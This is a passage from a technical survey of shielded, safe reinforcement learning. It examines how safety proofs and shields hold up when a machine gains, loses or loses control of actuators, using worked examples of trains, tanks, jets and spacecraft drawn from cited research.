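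In one simulation, a vehicle had to stay within a square while a disturbance pushed it around. Under the strictest limits, which required a 90 per cent chance of staying safe and of ending near the start, the learned model predicted safety with a mean squared error of 0.70, compared with 0.002 without limits. The strict learner used only a small set of controls and learned little about the rest. A learner that keeps a new actuator near its neutral setting would likewise learn little about the actuator's other settings.

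### Proofs that need a way back

Some proofs, such as Turchetta and colleagues' for the Mars rover, also require that the agent can return. Brogat-Motte and colleagues list Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) among earlier methods that rely on recovery policies. Their own method requires each run to end, with probability at least 1 − ξ, in a region from which the operator can reset the system. They note that a batch chemical reactor can often be reset only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

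Using a new actuator can close a route that the proof relies on. If the rover gains a digging blade, for example, it could strand itself by cutting a trench across its only route. Digging also changes the slope of ground that the rover has already certified. Because the proof assumes that the terrain stays the same, it no longer covers even the old moves there.

In other proofs, this requirement is less obvious. ActSafe's theorem assumes that every episode starts from the same state. If a new action bends a robot's arm in the fifth episode, the sixth starts from a different state, and the theorem no longer applies.

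Data are of limited help in finding irreversible actions, since a single trial may prevent any more. Starting with small settings works only if the effect grows gradually. Some effects are sudden, such as a latch closing or a fuel igniting, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave such abrupt changes to future work. Their threshold also applies to each run separately, so the risk of a failed reset accumulates over many runs, just as risk accumulates under a shield that limits it only at each step.

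A shield that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can also let an agent commit to a course whose danger lies beyond those steps. In one environment from the adaptive-shield experiments, the agent chooses between two roads and must follow its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but risks an accident. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent's final policy was to take the risky road, and 40 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, the final policy was to take the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe.

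### Models in which actions arrive

Some researchers have studied agents that discover actions during learning, but their theorems are about reward rather than safety. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014), the agent knows only some of its actions and has a special "explore" action that may reveal another. Let D(1, t) be the probability that the t-th attempt reveals an action when one remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. If the sum of D(1, t) over all t is infinite, an algorithm can learn to earn a nearly optimal reward. If the sum is finite and no attempt is certain to succeed, there are cases in which no algorithm can.

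The table gives three examples with one missing action. Halpern and colleagues work out the last one.

| Chance of discovery on attempt t | Chance of still missing the action after t attempts | Attempts for 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9ᵗ | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 99 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), always above ½ | Impossible |

How fast the sum grows determines how long learning takes. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, learning takes polynomial time. If it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, learning can take exponential time.

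None of this limits accidents. The algorithm starts by assuming that an unfamiliar action earns the highest possible reward, which is the opposite of default deny. It treats an action as known in a state only after trying it there a set number of times. That number is about 64 billion for 10 states, a planning time of 10 steps, rewards up to 1 and a permitted loss of 0.1. Halpern and colleagues also assume that exploring never changes the state. This is reasonable for a chess player who is thinking, but not for a robot that looks for new abilities by sending random commands to its motors.

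Their reward guarantee can also become meaningless if an action is irreversible. They judge a policy by its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. Suppose the model contains a trap that gives no reward and has no exit. Every policy scores zero from the trap, so the standard for "nearly optimal" is zero, and an agent that enters the trap still meets that standard.

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), the agent learns about unknown actions from an expert, who also helps it discover relevant facts it didn't know to observe. The paper's example is a drug with harmful side effects in patients who carry a newly discovered genetic trait. The method guarantees nearly optimal behaviour in the long run, but the expert normally steps in only after the agent's results have been poor enough, and then names an action that would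 have been better. This can improve later decisions, but a safety proof would need the expert to warn the agent before it acts.

*Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* assumes that every action, present or future, has a position in a hidden space, and that nearby actions have similar effects. If two actions are a distance x apart, their next-state probabilities differ by at most ρx in total. The method learns this space by predicting which action caused each observed transition. When new actions arrive, it mainly updates the part that links positions to available actions, so the agent need not start again. According to the abstract, the approach worked efficiently on large-scale real-world problems.

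The paper's first theorem limits the reward an agent loses because it has only some of the possible actions. The loss is at most

γρg · R / (1 − γ)²,

where g measures the gaps between available actions, R is the largest reward per step and γ is now the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = R = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a limit of 9, on a scale where total reward runs from −10 to 10. A gap of 0.01 gives 0.9. The theorem says nothing about how much harm the agent may do while it learns to use a new action.

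The same smoothness assumption could support a safety bound, though the paper does not derive one. If an old action's risk is q, the risk of a new action at distance x is at most q + ρx/2, provided the agent acts equally safely afterwards. With q = 1 per cent, ρ = 1 and x = 0.04, the new action's risk is at most 3 per cent, so a shield with a 5 per cent limit could permit it before anyone had tried it. The designer would need to know ρ and the new action's position in advance to use this bound. In the paper, the agent knows neither, and it learns an action's position from the transitions the action causes.

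## What happens when an actuator is lost or stops obeying?

Losing an actuator is harder to deal with than gaining one. The agent can leave a new actuator at its neutral setting and carry on as before. But a shield's guarantee requires that the agent always has a safe action available, and a lost actuator may have provided the only one.

### Losing the safe action

Losing an actuator can leave the agent with fewer actions, so the backward computation may mark more states as dangerous. If the remaining actions work as before, the winning region can shrink but not grow. This follows from the definitions Alshiekh and colleagues give, although they do not consider lost actuators.

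A shield's safety guarantee sometimes survives the loss of an actuator. An engineer can check by deleting the lost commands from the shield's list of permitted actions for each state. If every state in the winning region still has a permitted action, the region is unchanged and the original proof by induction still holds. If any state has none, that state has become dangerous, states that lead to it may also become dangerous, and the engineer has to recompute the region.

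By then the machine may already be outside the new region. No strategy can ensure the specification from such a state (*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A recomputed shield may still avoid an accident if the environment is milder than the worst case, but it can't guarantee this.

The shield may also fail to detect the loss, because the agent can still send commands to a broken actuator. In Alshiekh and colleagues' post-posed shield, the designer fixes in advance which safe action replaces a blocked one. If that replacement needs the broken actuator, the shield sends a command that does not work, even if another safe action exists.

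Some safety filters depend on a single backup policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines their recoverable set as the states from which the backup policy reaches a known safe region within a fixed time without leaving the safe set. If the backup policy needs an actuator that no longer works, the recoverable set is based on manoeuvres that the machine can't perform. The proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) depends on its backup controller in the same way, because it assumes that the controller keeps the system inside a certified region.

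Shields that compare the risks of the available actions become more permissive after a loss. In the earlier example with δ = 0.5, the rule of Jansen and colleagues permitted only action C (1 per cent risk) and blocked A (4 per cent) and B (7 per cent). If C fails and an engineer removes it from the model, the highest risk the rule permits rises from 2 per cent to at least 8 per cent. If the risks of A and B have not changed, the rule now permits both, although the lowest available risk has quadrupled. A fixed limit of 3 per cent would leave no permitted action, which *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) calls a deadlock.

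### Why a new actuator adds risk

An added actuator can later fail, and the amount of harm depends on whether the shield relies on it. In the earlier example of a train moving at 10 metres a second, an extra brake meant the train needed 40.75 metres of clear track before accelerating, instead of 71 metres.

If the shield uses the new figure, it allows the train to accelerate with 41 metres left. Suppose the extra brake then fails. One second later the train is travelling at 11 metres a second with 30.5 metres left. The old brake needs 60.5 metres to stop it, so the train overruns the limit by 30 metres. The failure would have done no harm if the shield had still used the old figure.

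The tank's drain creates a similar risk. When the tank holds 97 litres and its inlet must stay open for two more seconds, it is safe only if the drain works. The original shield would have prevented the tank from reaching this state.

A designer can avoid this by keeping the machine inside the old winning region. If the new actuator then fails at its neutral setting, the system is the old one again, so the old guarantee applies. This restriction gives up much of the new actuator's benefit, however, and it does not help if the actuator jams at another setting, since a drain that jams open, for example, can empty the tank from any level.

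Actuators can also fail partially. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) points out that a worn robot joint often keeps moving, but with less force, a slower response or occasional dropouts. Most learned controllers for damaged robots assume only a few predefined faults, such as a locked joint. Even a small loss of strength can invalidate a safety proof. If the train's original brake weakens by 20 per cent, the guard should require 86 metres instead of 71.

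When an actuator fails only occasionally, a designer can ask how many failures a strategy tolerates. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) studies strategies that still win if at most a given number of disturbances occur. In the tank example, a valve that fails to close on one command can let in 2 more litres. Tolerating one such failure lowers the limit for opening the valve from 93 litres to 91, and tolerating two lowers it to 89.

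### Actuators that act on their own

In 2021 a software failure made the thrusters of the Nauka module misfire after it docked with the International Space Station. The station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters eventually counteracted Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel.

Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, call this a partial loss of control authority. The actuator keeps its full strength but no longer follows commands. They model the system as

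x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where A describes how the state x changes without any input, u contains the inputs that the controller still commands, and w contains those it has lost. Each input can take any value between −1 and 1. Sensors on the actuators let the controller react to the current w, but it does not know future values. In the language of games, the lost actuator's moves now belong to the environment.

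Let BU be the set of all effects that the working actuators can produce together. The control that remains after the worst uncontrolled input is

Z = {z ∈ BU : z − Cw ∈ BU for every possible w}.

If Z is empty, the lost actuators can overpower the working ones, and the controller can't guarantee that the system will return to its resting point. If Z extends in every direction, the controller can always bring the system back, provided the system doesn't move away exponentially on its own.

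For example, three motors push a cart along a track, and each can contribute a speed between −1 and 1. If one motor goes out of control, the other two can together contribute between −2 and 2. Cancelling the faulty motor takes at most 1, so they can still guarantee any net speed between −1 and 1. The cart can still go anywhere, but its guaranteed top speed falls from 3 to 1. With only two motors, the working one could hold the cart still but could not guarantee to move it.

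Suppose engineers add a fourth motor with a strength of 4. The cart can go faster, but if the new motor goes out of control, the other three cannot counteract it, though they could if its strength were 2.

Bouvier and Ornik (2020), in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, found the same problem in a model of a fighter jet with twelve actuators. The two that swivel the engine's exhaust are far stronger than the others. The jet could tolerate losing control of any one of the other ten, but not of either of these two. Removing both did not help, because no other actuator could then counteract the rudder.

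Limiting the two strong actuators to 1.4 per cent of their range made the jet resilient to losing control of any single actuator, but it made the undamaged jet slower to respond. The analysis assumes that the pilot never loses control of the engine's main thrust. The limit would have to be mechanical, because a software limit may have no effect on an actuator that no longer responds to commands.

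A simpler model of the jet shows why the actuators' ranges matter. The canard, a small wing near the nose, has a pitch effect of 1.65 per unit of deflection, and the two elevons on the main wing have 1.27 each, so together the elevons seem able to counteract it. The rudder has a turning effect of 0.88, but the elevons have only 0.28 each, so a runaway rudder would overpower them.

The canard can deflect by up to 55 degrees, but the elevons by only 30. At full deflection, the canard's effect is 1.65 × 55, or about 91, and the elevons' combined effect is 2 × 1.27 × 30, or about 76, so a canard stuck at its limit would overpower them. The 2020 theory doesn't capture this because it limits the total energy of the inputs over time. Bouvier and Ornik call this energy limit their most limiting assumption, and their 2022 theory gives each actuator its own limit.

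An uncontrolled actuator can also be a problem when it does nothing. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (Bouvier, Panag and colleagues, 2023) studies a spacecraft with five thrusters that flies around a satellite to inspect it. If the spacecraft loses control of thruster 4, the other thrusters can cancel the unwanted push and still have over 800 times the thrust that the planned path requires. If it loses control of any other thruster, it can no longer follow the path. Thruster 1, for instance, is the only one that can push the craft in its direction, so the craft can't accelerate that way if thruster 1 stays off.

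### Locked, weakened and uncontrolled actuators

According to Bouvier and Ornik, research on actuator failures usually covers actuators that lock in place or lose strength. A locked valve has a constant effect, so the controller can measure it once and adjust. A weakened motor still follows commands, but within a smaller range. An uncontrolled actuator, however, can produce any output in its full range at any time.

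A controller that can handle an uncontrolled actuator can also handle the same actuator if it locks or weakens, because w could have taken any of those values. This assumes that the fault changes nothing else. If a robot loses a leg, its weight and balance also change, so the model no longer describes the robot.

The theory also depends on measuring the faulty actuator's output. In the simpler jet model, a standard robust controller without a measurement of the canard's current output could guarantee only that the jet would come within a radius of 5.9 of its target, and the jet was already that close at the start. With the measurement, the theory guaranteed that the jet could reach a target of any size within the energy limit.

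Sensors and thrusters take time to respond, so a real controller can't cancel a fault at once. Bouvier and colleagues deal with this delay by predicting the spacecraft's state. In simulation, their controller kept the spacecraft accurately on its inspection path after losing control of thruster 4, despite the delay.

Being able to reach a target does not mean that the machine stays safe on the way. The earlier vehicle approaches an obstacle at 2 metres a second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It is 3 metres away and needs 2 metres to stop. If a small thruster jams on and pushes it forward at 0.5 metres per second squared, the brake is still stronger, but the vehicle now needs 4 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 1 metre a second. Bouvier and Ornik leave how to avoid dangerous states after a loss of control to future work.

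A fault can also make the system too slow to satisfy a rule that has a deadline. In one example, a worker takes over the door and window of one room in a three-room building. From the chosen starting temperatures, the controller may then need 2.6 times as long to bring all the rooms to the target.

*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) includes dangerous states in systems that move in discrete steps. The controller normally restricts what the system may do, but after an attack the system can do anything physically possible. The method therefore looks for a strategy that avoids unsafe and vulnerable states after an attack and can still reach a region where the system is robust.

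### Experiments with damaged robots

Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that keep learning as conditions change. One of its main problems is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task erases the ability to do an earlier one. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) adds a safety rule to this problem.

The experiments used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each had to travel as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, the robot lost its front or back legs or got them back. Each learner was told when a change occurred and trained for 8 million steps, with five repetitions.

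The experiment compared three methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits each update of the policy to keep the expected safety cost below a ceiling. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parts of a neural network that mattered most for earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues added EWC to PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores safety costs. Their own method, Safe EWC, also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

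The table shows the results for the undamaged robots. Forgetting is the percentage drop in reward between the end of one period without damage and the start of the next. A negative figure means the robot improved in between.

| Method | HalfCheetah: safety cost | HalfCheetah: forgetting | Ant: safety cost | Ant: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 787 | 47% | 874 | 15% |
| PPO with EWC | 25,044 | 26% | 11,543 | −402% |
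| Safe EWC | 680 | 20% | 323 | −507% |

CPO kept speed-limit violations low but forgot more of what it had learned than PPO with EWC, which largely ignored the limit. Safe EWC did better than CPO on both measures, although it still broke the limit. The large negative figures for the Ant arise partly because the two EWC methods learned slowly at first and so had more room to improve.

Damage often reduced violations. The HalfCheetah trained by PPO with EWC had a safety cost of 25,044 when intact and 1,074 without its back leg. Coursey and colleagues attribute such low costs to poorer performance, since a slow robot has fewer chances to break a speed limit. This test of actuator loss is therefore mild. A tank that must not overflow is a harder case, because the broken actuator may be the one that prevents the overflow.

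A later, larger benchmark, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), compared eight algorithms on the same two robots and a robot arm. The arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. After a robot lost a leg, the agent could still send commands to the missing joints, but the commands had no effect, as with the stuck valve.

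No algorithm combined good performance, little forgetting and few violations in all three environments. On the HalfCheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest average safety cost, 393, compared with 496 for CPO and 7,368 for plain PPO. With the arm, Safe EWC's safety cost was about a third of CPO's, but it completed only 14 per cent of tasks, while CPO completed 85 per cent.

Coursey and colleagues also report that violations rose at the start of new tasks, even though the safety rule had not changed. With the arm, CPO's violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned later. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, perhaps because it attempted so little. The arm was undamaged, so this example shows the effect of a new task rather than a lost actuator.

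*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a method meant to prevent such failures by adjusting the safety limits before conditions change. LILAC+ predicts future conditions and sets the limits to suit them. It also tightens the limits if conditions may change faster than the agent can adapt, and divides the remaining safety budget among the remaining steps. If the agent proposes an action outside the limits, the method replaces it.

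The test simulated a car merging onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. An unconstrained learner averaged 165.10 violations, one with fixed limits averaged 4.76, and LILAC+ averaged 1.55. The average reward also fell, from 177.56 for the unconstrained learner to 119.48 for the one with fixed limits and 109.70 for LILAC+.

The car never lost an actuator, and LILAC+ read the current conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real machine would have to detect a fault. Tomashevskiy states that safety depends on accurate predictions, valid limits and a safe action or workable fallback. Losing an actuator can remove that fallback.

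### What the experiments mean for shielded agents

None of these learning methods offers a hard guarantee for a damaged machine. Both studies by Coursey and colleagues use soft safety constraints, which are meant to keep violations low but still allow them, and the 2026 benchmark lists hard constraints as an open problem. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), a learned controller succeeded in 70.2 per cent of runs with four failed thrusters and no fault sensors. That success rate is useful in an emergency, but it is not a guarantee like a shield's proof, which has to cover every run its model allows.

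The results on forgetting mostly do not apply to a formal shield. Its lists of permitted actions are separate from the learner's neural network, so retraining the agent to walk without a leg can't erase them. Forgetting matters if the safety argument includes a policy that is still learning. For example, a fallback policy that adapts to a damaged robot may no longer be safe once the robot is repaired.

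The rise in violations after a change is more relevant, because a shield computed for an intact robot may also be wrong for a damaged one. A learner can correct its policy with new data, but a wrong fixed shield stays wrong until someone recomputes it. These experiments can't show how often that would cause an accident, because none of them used a formally verified shield. To test this, an experiment would have to disable an actuator that the shield's safe actions depend on. A simulated engine failure with precomputed unsafe tubes comes closer to such a test.

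## Can a proof be written in advance to cover later changes?

Designers can prove safety once for a whole family of machines by using variables for the numbers that may change, as in the earlier train proof. This avoids some of the work of recomputing a shield after a hardware change. It is still difficult to find the right values while the machine runs and to know whether the changed machine still belongs to the family.

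### A train with an unknown response

In a second version of the train example, Feng and colleagues no longer assume that the shield has exact numbers. The agent commands an acceleration u, but the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. A worn motor and brake could lower θ, for example, and a steady tailwind could raise φ.

The shield works with bounds on these constants. If θ lies between θ₁ and θ₂, and φ is at most φ₂, then full braking slows the train at a rate of at least b = θ₁B − φ₂. A command u of zero or more accelerates it by at most a = θ₂u + φ₂. The shield permits such a command only if

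x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b ≤ e.

This is the earlier guard with worst-case values in place of exact ones. Suppose the train travels at 10 metres a second, B and T are both 1, and the agent commands u = 1. If θ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and φ is at most 0.1, the shield requires 102 metres of clear track. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.05 and φ to at most 0.05, it requires 79 metres. If θ were known to be exactly 1 and φ exactly 0, it would require the original 71 metres.

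Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds can only make the invariant more permissive. Otherwise, the train could enter a state that the shield treats as safe, and new information could then make that state unsafe while the train is still in it.

The bounds come from noisy measurements of the train's acceleration. Dividing the difference in acceleration between two measurements by the difference in command gives an estimate of θ. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the commands are 1 and −1. With one pair of measurements, the upper bound must be 0.34 above the estimate to keep the chance that θ exceeds the bound at one in a million. Averaging 100 separate pairs reduces this margin to 0.034.

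Each statistical update uses part of an error budget ε. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the shield keeps using the existing bounds. A learned policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine. Its inputs indicate which measurements exist but not their values, and the software never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle. Without these restrictions, the agent could select only the measurements that favour a looser shield, and the stated error probabilities would be wrong.

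The main theorem covers the whole system, including the statistics. If the environment fits the model and the run starts in a state that satisfies the invariant with correct bounds, the entire run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. When each training episode has a new budget, the risks add up. For 10,000 episodes with a budget of 10⁻⁷ each, the total risk is at most 0.1 per cent.

### Four case studies

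Feng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In the first, a train carried goods up and down the same hill and had to estimate the slope. In the second, a train ran on a new track in every episode. In the third, a robot had to cross a river at night by a bridge it could find only with its lamp. In the fourth, an aircraft had to avoid another that might not follow collision-avoidance rules.

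The table shows averages over three training runs. The fixed shield used the same safety model but never updated its bounds.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, accurate sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
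| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. The robot with the fixed shield never crossed the river, because its shield's estimate of the bridge's position remained too uncertain. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

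On the varied tracks with a noisy sensor, raising the error budget from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes during training.

The method also needs some manual proof work. The four tasks required 32 proofs, and KeYmaera X could complete 27 of them automatically or with trivial guidance. Feng and colleagues say an experienced user can prove the other five in under an hour.

### When the train leaves the family

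The theorem treats θ as constant throughout a run, and the software replaces a bound only with a tighter one. Suppose the bounds have narrowed to the second set above, and then the motor and brake weaken so that θ falls to 0.8, with φ = 0. The shield still permits full acceleration with 79 metres left, but the train now needs 83, so it overruns the limit by 4 metres.

Resetting the bounds after a fault does not always help. At 10 metres a second, the train needs at most 56 metres to stop under the narrow bounds but 62.5 metres with the weakened brake. If the fault occurs with 60 metres left, no choice of bounds can prevent an overrun.

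The framework also allows unknowns that vary, such as a slope that depends on the train's position, if the designer knows how fast they can change. The shield then loosens its bound on the unknown as the latest measurement gets older. The same technique could cover a brake that wears gradually, but not one that fails suddenly.

An upgrade can also make the assumed formula wrong. Suppose a booster triples the train's acceleration at full power but leaves coasting and braking unchanged. Commands of −1, 0 and 1 now produce accelerations of −1, 0 and 3, and no values of θ and φ fit all three. Even if the engineers restart the estimation, precise measurements at full braking and full power give θ = 2, and a precise measurement while coasting gives φ = 0. The shield then uses a model in which the train can both accelerate and brake at a rate of 2. It permits full power with 47 metres left, although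 the train needs 96.

Comparing measurements would reveal the problem, because coasting and full power together give θ = 3 rather than 2. But the theorem does not require this check. It assumes that the designer has translated every command the machine accepts into an action in the model, and that the model describes each action's effects correctly.

### Updating a model together with its proof

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) shows how to automate some changes to the formula itself. A verification-preserving update is a program that takes a model and the script of its safety proof, and produces a changed model with a script that proves the new model safe. Designers normally run these updates before deployment because rebuilding proofs takes a lot of computation.

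The library described in the paper contains updates that:

- replace a letter, such as the braking rate, with a measured number;
- detect automatically which letters stand for such quantities;
- replace a worst-case limit with a closer approximation;
- add a disturbance to the equations of motion and adjust the controller's guards;
- make a stationary obstacle move in a circle;
- derive equations of motion and a safe controller from data, without an initial model.

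None of these adds a control choice to an existing controller. The disturbance update comes closest, since it could represent a new actuator that someone else operates within a known limit. The last one builds a controller from scratch rather than extending one that already has a proof.

The definition would allow an update that adds a choice to the controller. In differential dynamic logic, a controller with several choices is safe if each choice is safe, so the proof could keep its old cases and add one for the new choice. Someone would have to work out that case for each kind of actuator, including its guard and its effect on the motion.

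### Keeping several models at once

The updates produce a set of candidate models, which the second part of Fulton and Platzer's method narrows down during operation. At each step, the program removes every model that is inconsistent with the last observed change. It then permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

The proof assumes that one of the original models is accurate. That model is always consistent with what happens, so the program never removes it and permits only actions that are safe under it. The method also needs each state to have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models. A more active version favours actions that distinguish between models, so that the shield becomes less restrictive sooner.

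Suppose the train's braking rate might be 1 or 0.8 metres per second squared. At 10 metres a second, the train needs 71 metres of track ahead before it may accelerate under the first model and 86 under the second, so the shield starts by requiring 86. If the train then brakes at a rate of 1, the program removes the 0.8 model and the requirement falls to 71.

If the brake later weakens to 0.8, the remaining model fails too and the set is empty. Read literally, the published algorithm then permits every action, because it has no models left to check actions against. The theorem does not cover this case because no accurate model remains, so the software has to treat it as a fault, like an empty belief support. Putting all the original models back would restore the stricter rule, and also the guarantee if the train still had enough room to stop.

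Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a cruise control that adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. An unknown factor, which changed only between episodes, multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method avoided all safety violations, had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier shield that relied on a single model, and earned more reward. In a second test, a car had to pass through an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian. The program restored the full set of models between the two tasks, as it would have to do for the train after its fault.

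### One unsafe tube for many control limits

In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to calculate unsafe tubes in advance for a range of control limits. They treat the limit as an extra state variable that never changes. A neural network learns the value function V(x, t; β), where x is the state, t is time and β sets the limit. If an actuator weakens, the controller enters the new β and immediately has the matching tube.

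In the main example, one vehicle tries to avoid a pursuer. Both move at 0.75 metres a second, and they collide if they come within 0.25 metres of each other. The pursuer can turn at up to 3 radians a second. The evader can normally turn at up to 5 radians a second in either direction, but a simulated engine failure halves this to 2.5 until a later repair. Training the network took 1 hour 15 minutes on one graphics card, hardly longer than training it for a single turning limit.

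With the fixed tube, the evader kept heading north after the failure because its filter still classified the situation as safe. It started evading too late and collided with the pursuer. With the updated tube, the evader started evading immediately and narrowly escaped.

However, the escape does not show that safety was guaranteed. When the engine failed, the evader was already inside the larger unsafe tube, where the best possible pursuer could have forced a collision if the failure had lasted. Evading immediately gained time, and the repair restored full turning power when the evader was just outside the normal tube. To be safe through a failure of any length, the evader would have had to stay outside the larger tube from the start, which would have restricted its movement even with a working engine.

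This gap exists because each tube is calculated for a constant control limit β and does not cover the moment when β changes. An increase in control authority causes no difficulty, but after a decrease, someone has to check that the current state lies outside the new tube.

The tube is also a neural approximation, and Borquez and colleagues say they provide no formal guarantee for it. The network may classify a state as safe when a collision is unavoidable. If someone proved that its values were never wrong by more than 0.05 metres, the filter could treat every state with a value of 0.05 or less as unsafe. The evasive command would need a separate check, because it depends on the network's slope as well as its value.

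The network can handle more variables than conventional methods, which calculate V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, each extra parameter multiplies the work by 100, so these methods are mostly limited to six variables. Borquez and colleagues also trained a network for a three-vehicle problem with twelve variables, of which nine describe the state and three are adjustable collision distances.

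### Repairing a broken specification

The methods so far need a list or range of possible changes. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* instead describes a program that repairs the specification after an assumption fails. The specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must meet. When a monitor detects a broken assumption, the program pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to allow what has just happened. If the agent can no longer meet the guarantees, the program weakens them too. It then computes a new shield.

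One of the paper's examples is a mine pump that must run after the water gets high but stay off after methane appears, to avoid an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no command satisfies both rules. The repaired specification requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

In tests that broke the assumption, an agent with the repairing shield always met the repaired rules. An agent whose fixed shield enforced both original rules where possible always failed. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen began to drop twice as fast as expected. The fixed shield never kept the oxygen from running out. The repairing shield always did, by dropping the requirement to rescue divers at two of the depths.

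The new guarantee may therefore differ from the old one. The repaired pump rule allows water to stay high while methane is present, so someone has to decide in advance which rule may be relaxed.

The repair is also limited to formulas about variables already in the specification. Suppose the water tank gets its extra inlet valve, but the specification has no variable for it. The level then rises while the original valve is shut, which breaks an assumption. The repair allows for such rises but attributes them to the environment. The environment could now fill the tank from any level, so the guarantee against overflow becomes unachievable. The program weakens it, even though the agent could prevent the overflow by closing the extra valve.

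### Inferring hidden physical parameters

Changes in friction or mass affect a robot without changing its list of commands. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, predict the next state as a weighted sum

b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a),

where s is the state, a the command, and the functions g are neural networks trained beforehand. During operation, the program adjusts only the weights b to fit recent observations. The shield predicts the result of several commands the policy might choose, subtracts a margin for prediction error, and keeps those that still look safe. If none does, it chooses the one that looks least dangerous.

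The theorem limits the long-run proportion of unsafe steps to

δ + q(1 − δ),

where δ is the chance that the prediction error exceeds its margin, and q allows for steps on which the shield finds no safe command. In the experiments, the target for δ was 2 per cent. Even with q = 0, the theorem would allow about 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. The result also assumes that the margins are as reliable as intended. It is therefore a much weaker promise than the one Feng and colleagues prove.

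In tests with two simulated robots and four tasks, Kwon and colleagues varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction beyond the range used in training. Their full method, which also trains the policy to avoid unsafe actions, earned high reward with few violations. It made episodes take 5 to 45 per cent longer to run.

The functions g accept commands of a fixed length, so the program cannot include a setting for an added motor. If that motor runs anyway, the program can adjust only the old weights, and there may be no values of those weights that describe the new motion.

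### Reserving a place for a future actuator

A designer who expects a particular actuator can include it in the proof before anyone fits it. Suppose the train may one day get a booster with a setting w between 0 and 1 and an unknown strength s of at most 2. The model becomes

acceleration = u + sw.

The present train has s = 0. The designer proves the guard for both commands, u and w, using the upper bound of 2 on s. As long as w = 0, the term sw is zero, so the reserved place adds no distance, and full acceleration from 10 metres a second still requires only 71 metres. When the agent uses the booster, with w = 1, the guard requires 96 metres.

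Fitting the booster during a run is then safe as well. The invariant is that the train can still stop with its ordinary brake, and this does not depend on s. Later measurements may lower the bound on s. If they show that s is at most 1, for example, the requirement with w = 1 falls from 96 metres to 83.

The designer has to keep the bound at 2 and take no measurements until the booster is in place. If the agent tries w = 1 before then, nothing happens, and the program estimates that s is close to 0. Once engineers fit the booster, the shield would permit its use with little more than 71 metres left.

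The model must also include the booster's side effects. The booster's weight could reduce the braking rate even at w = 0, so the proof must allow for that from the start. If the booster takes time to shut off, the model needs a variable for its remaining thrust.

None of this is possible for an actuator that nobody has foreseen. Suppose engineers instead fit a device that uncouples the last wagon. The model has no variable for the wagon's position, so no value of θ, φ or s can describe the wagon rolling away, and the safety rule, x ≤ e, applies only to the front of the train. A proof that assumed the new device could do anything would have to treat every use of it as potentially disastrous, so the shield would block it, just as default deny does.

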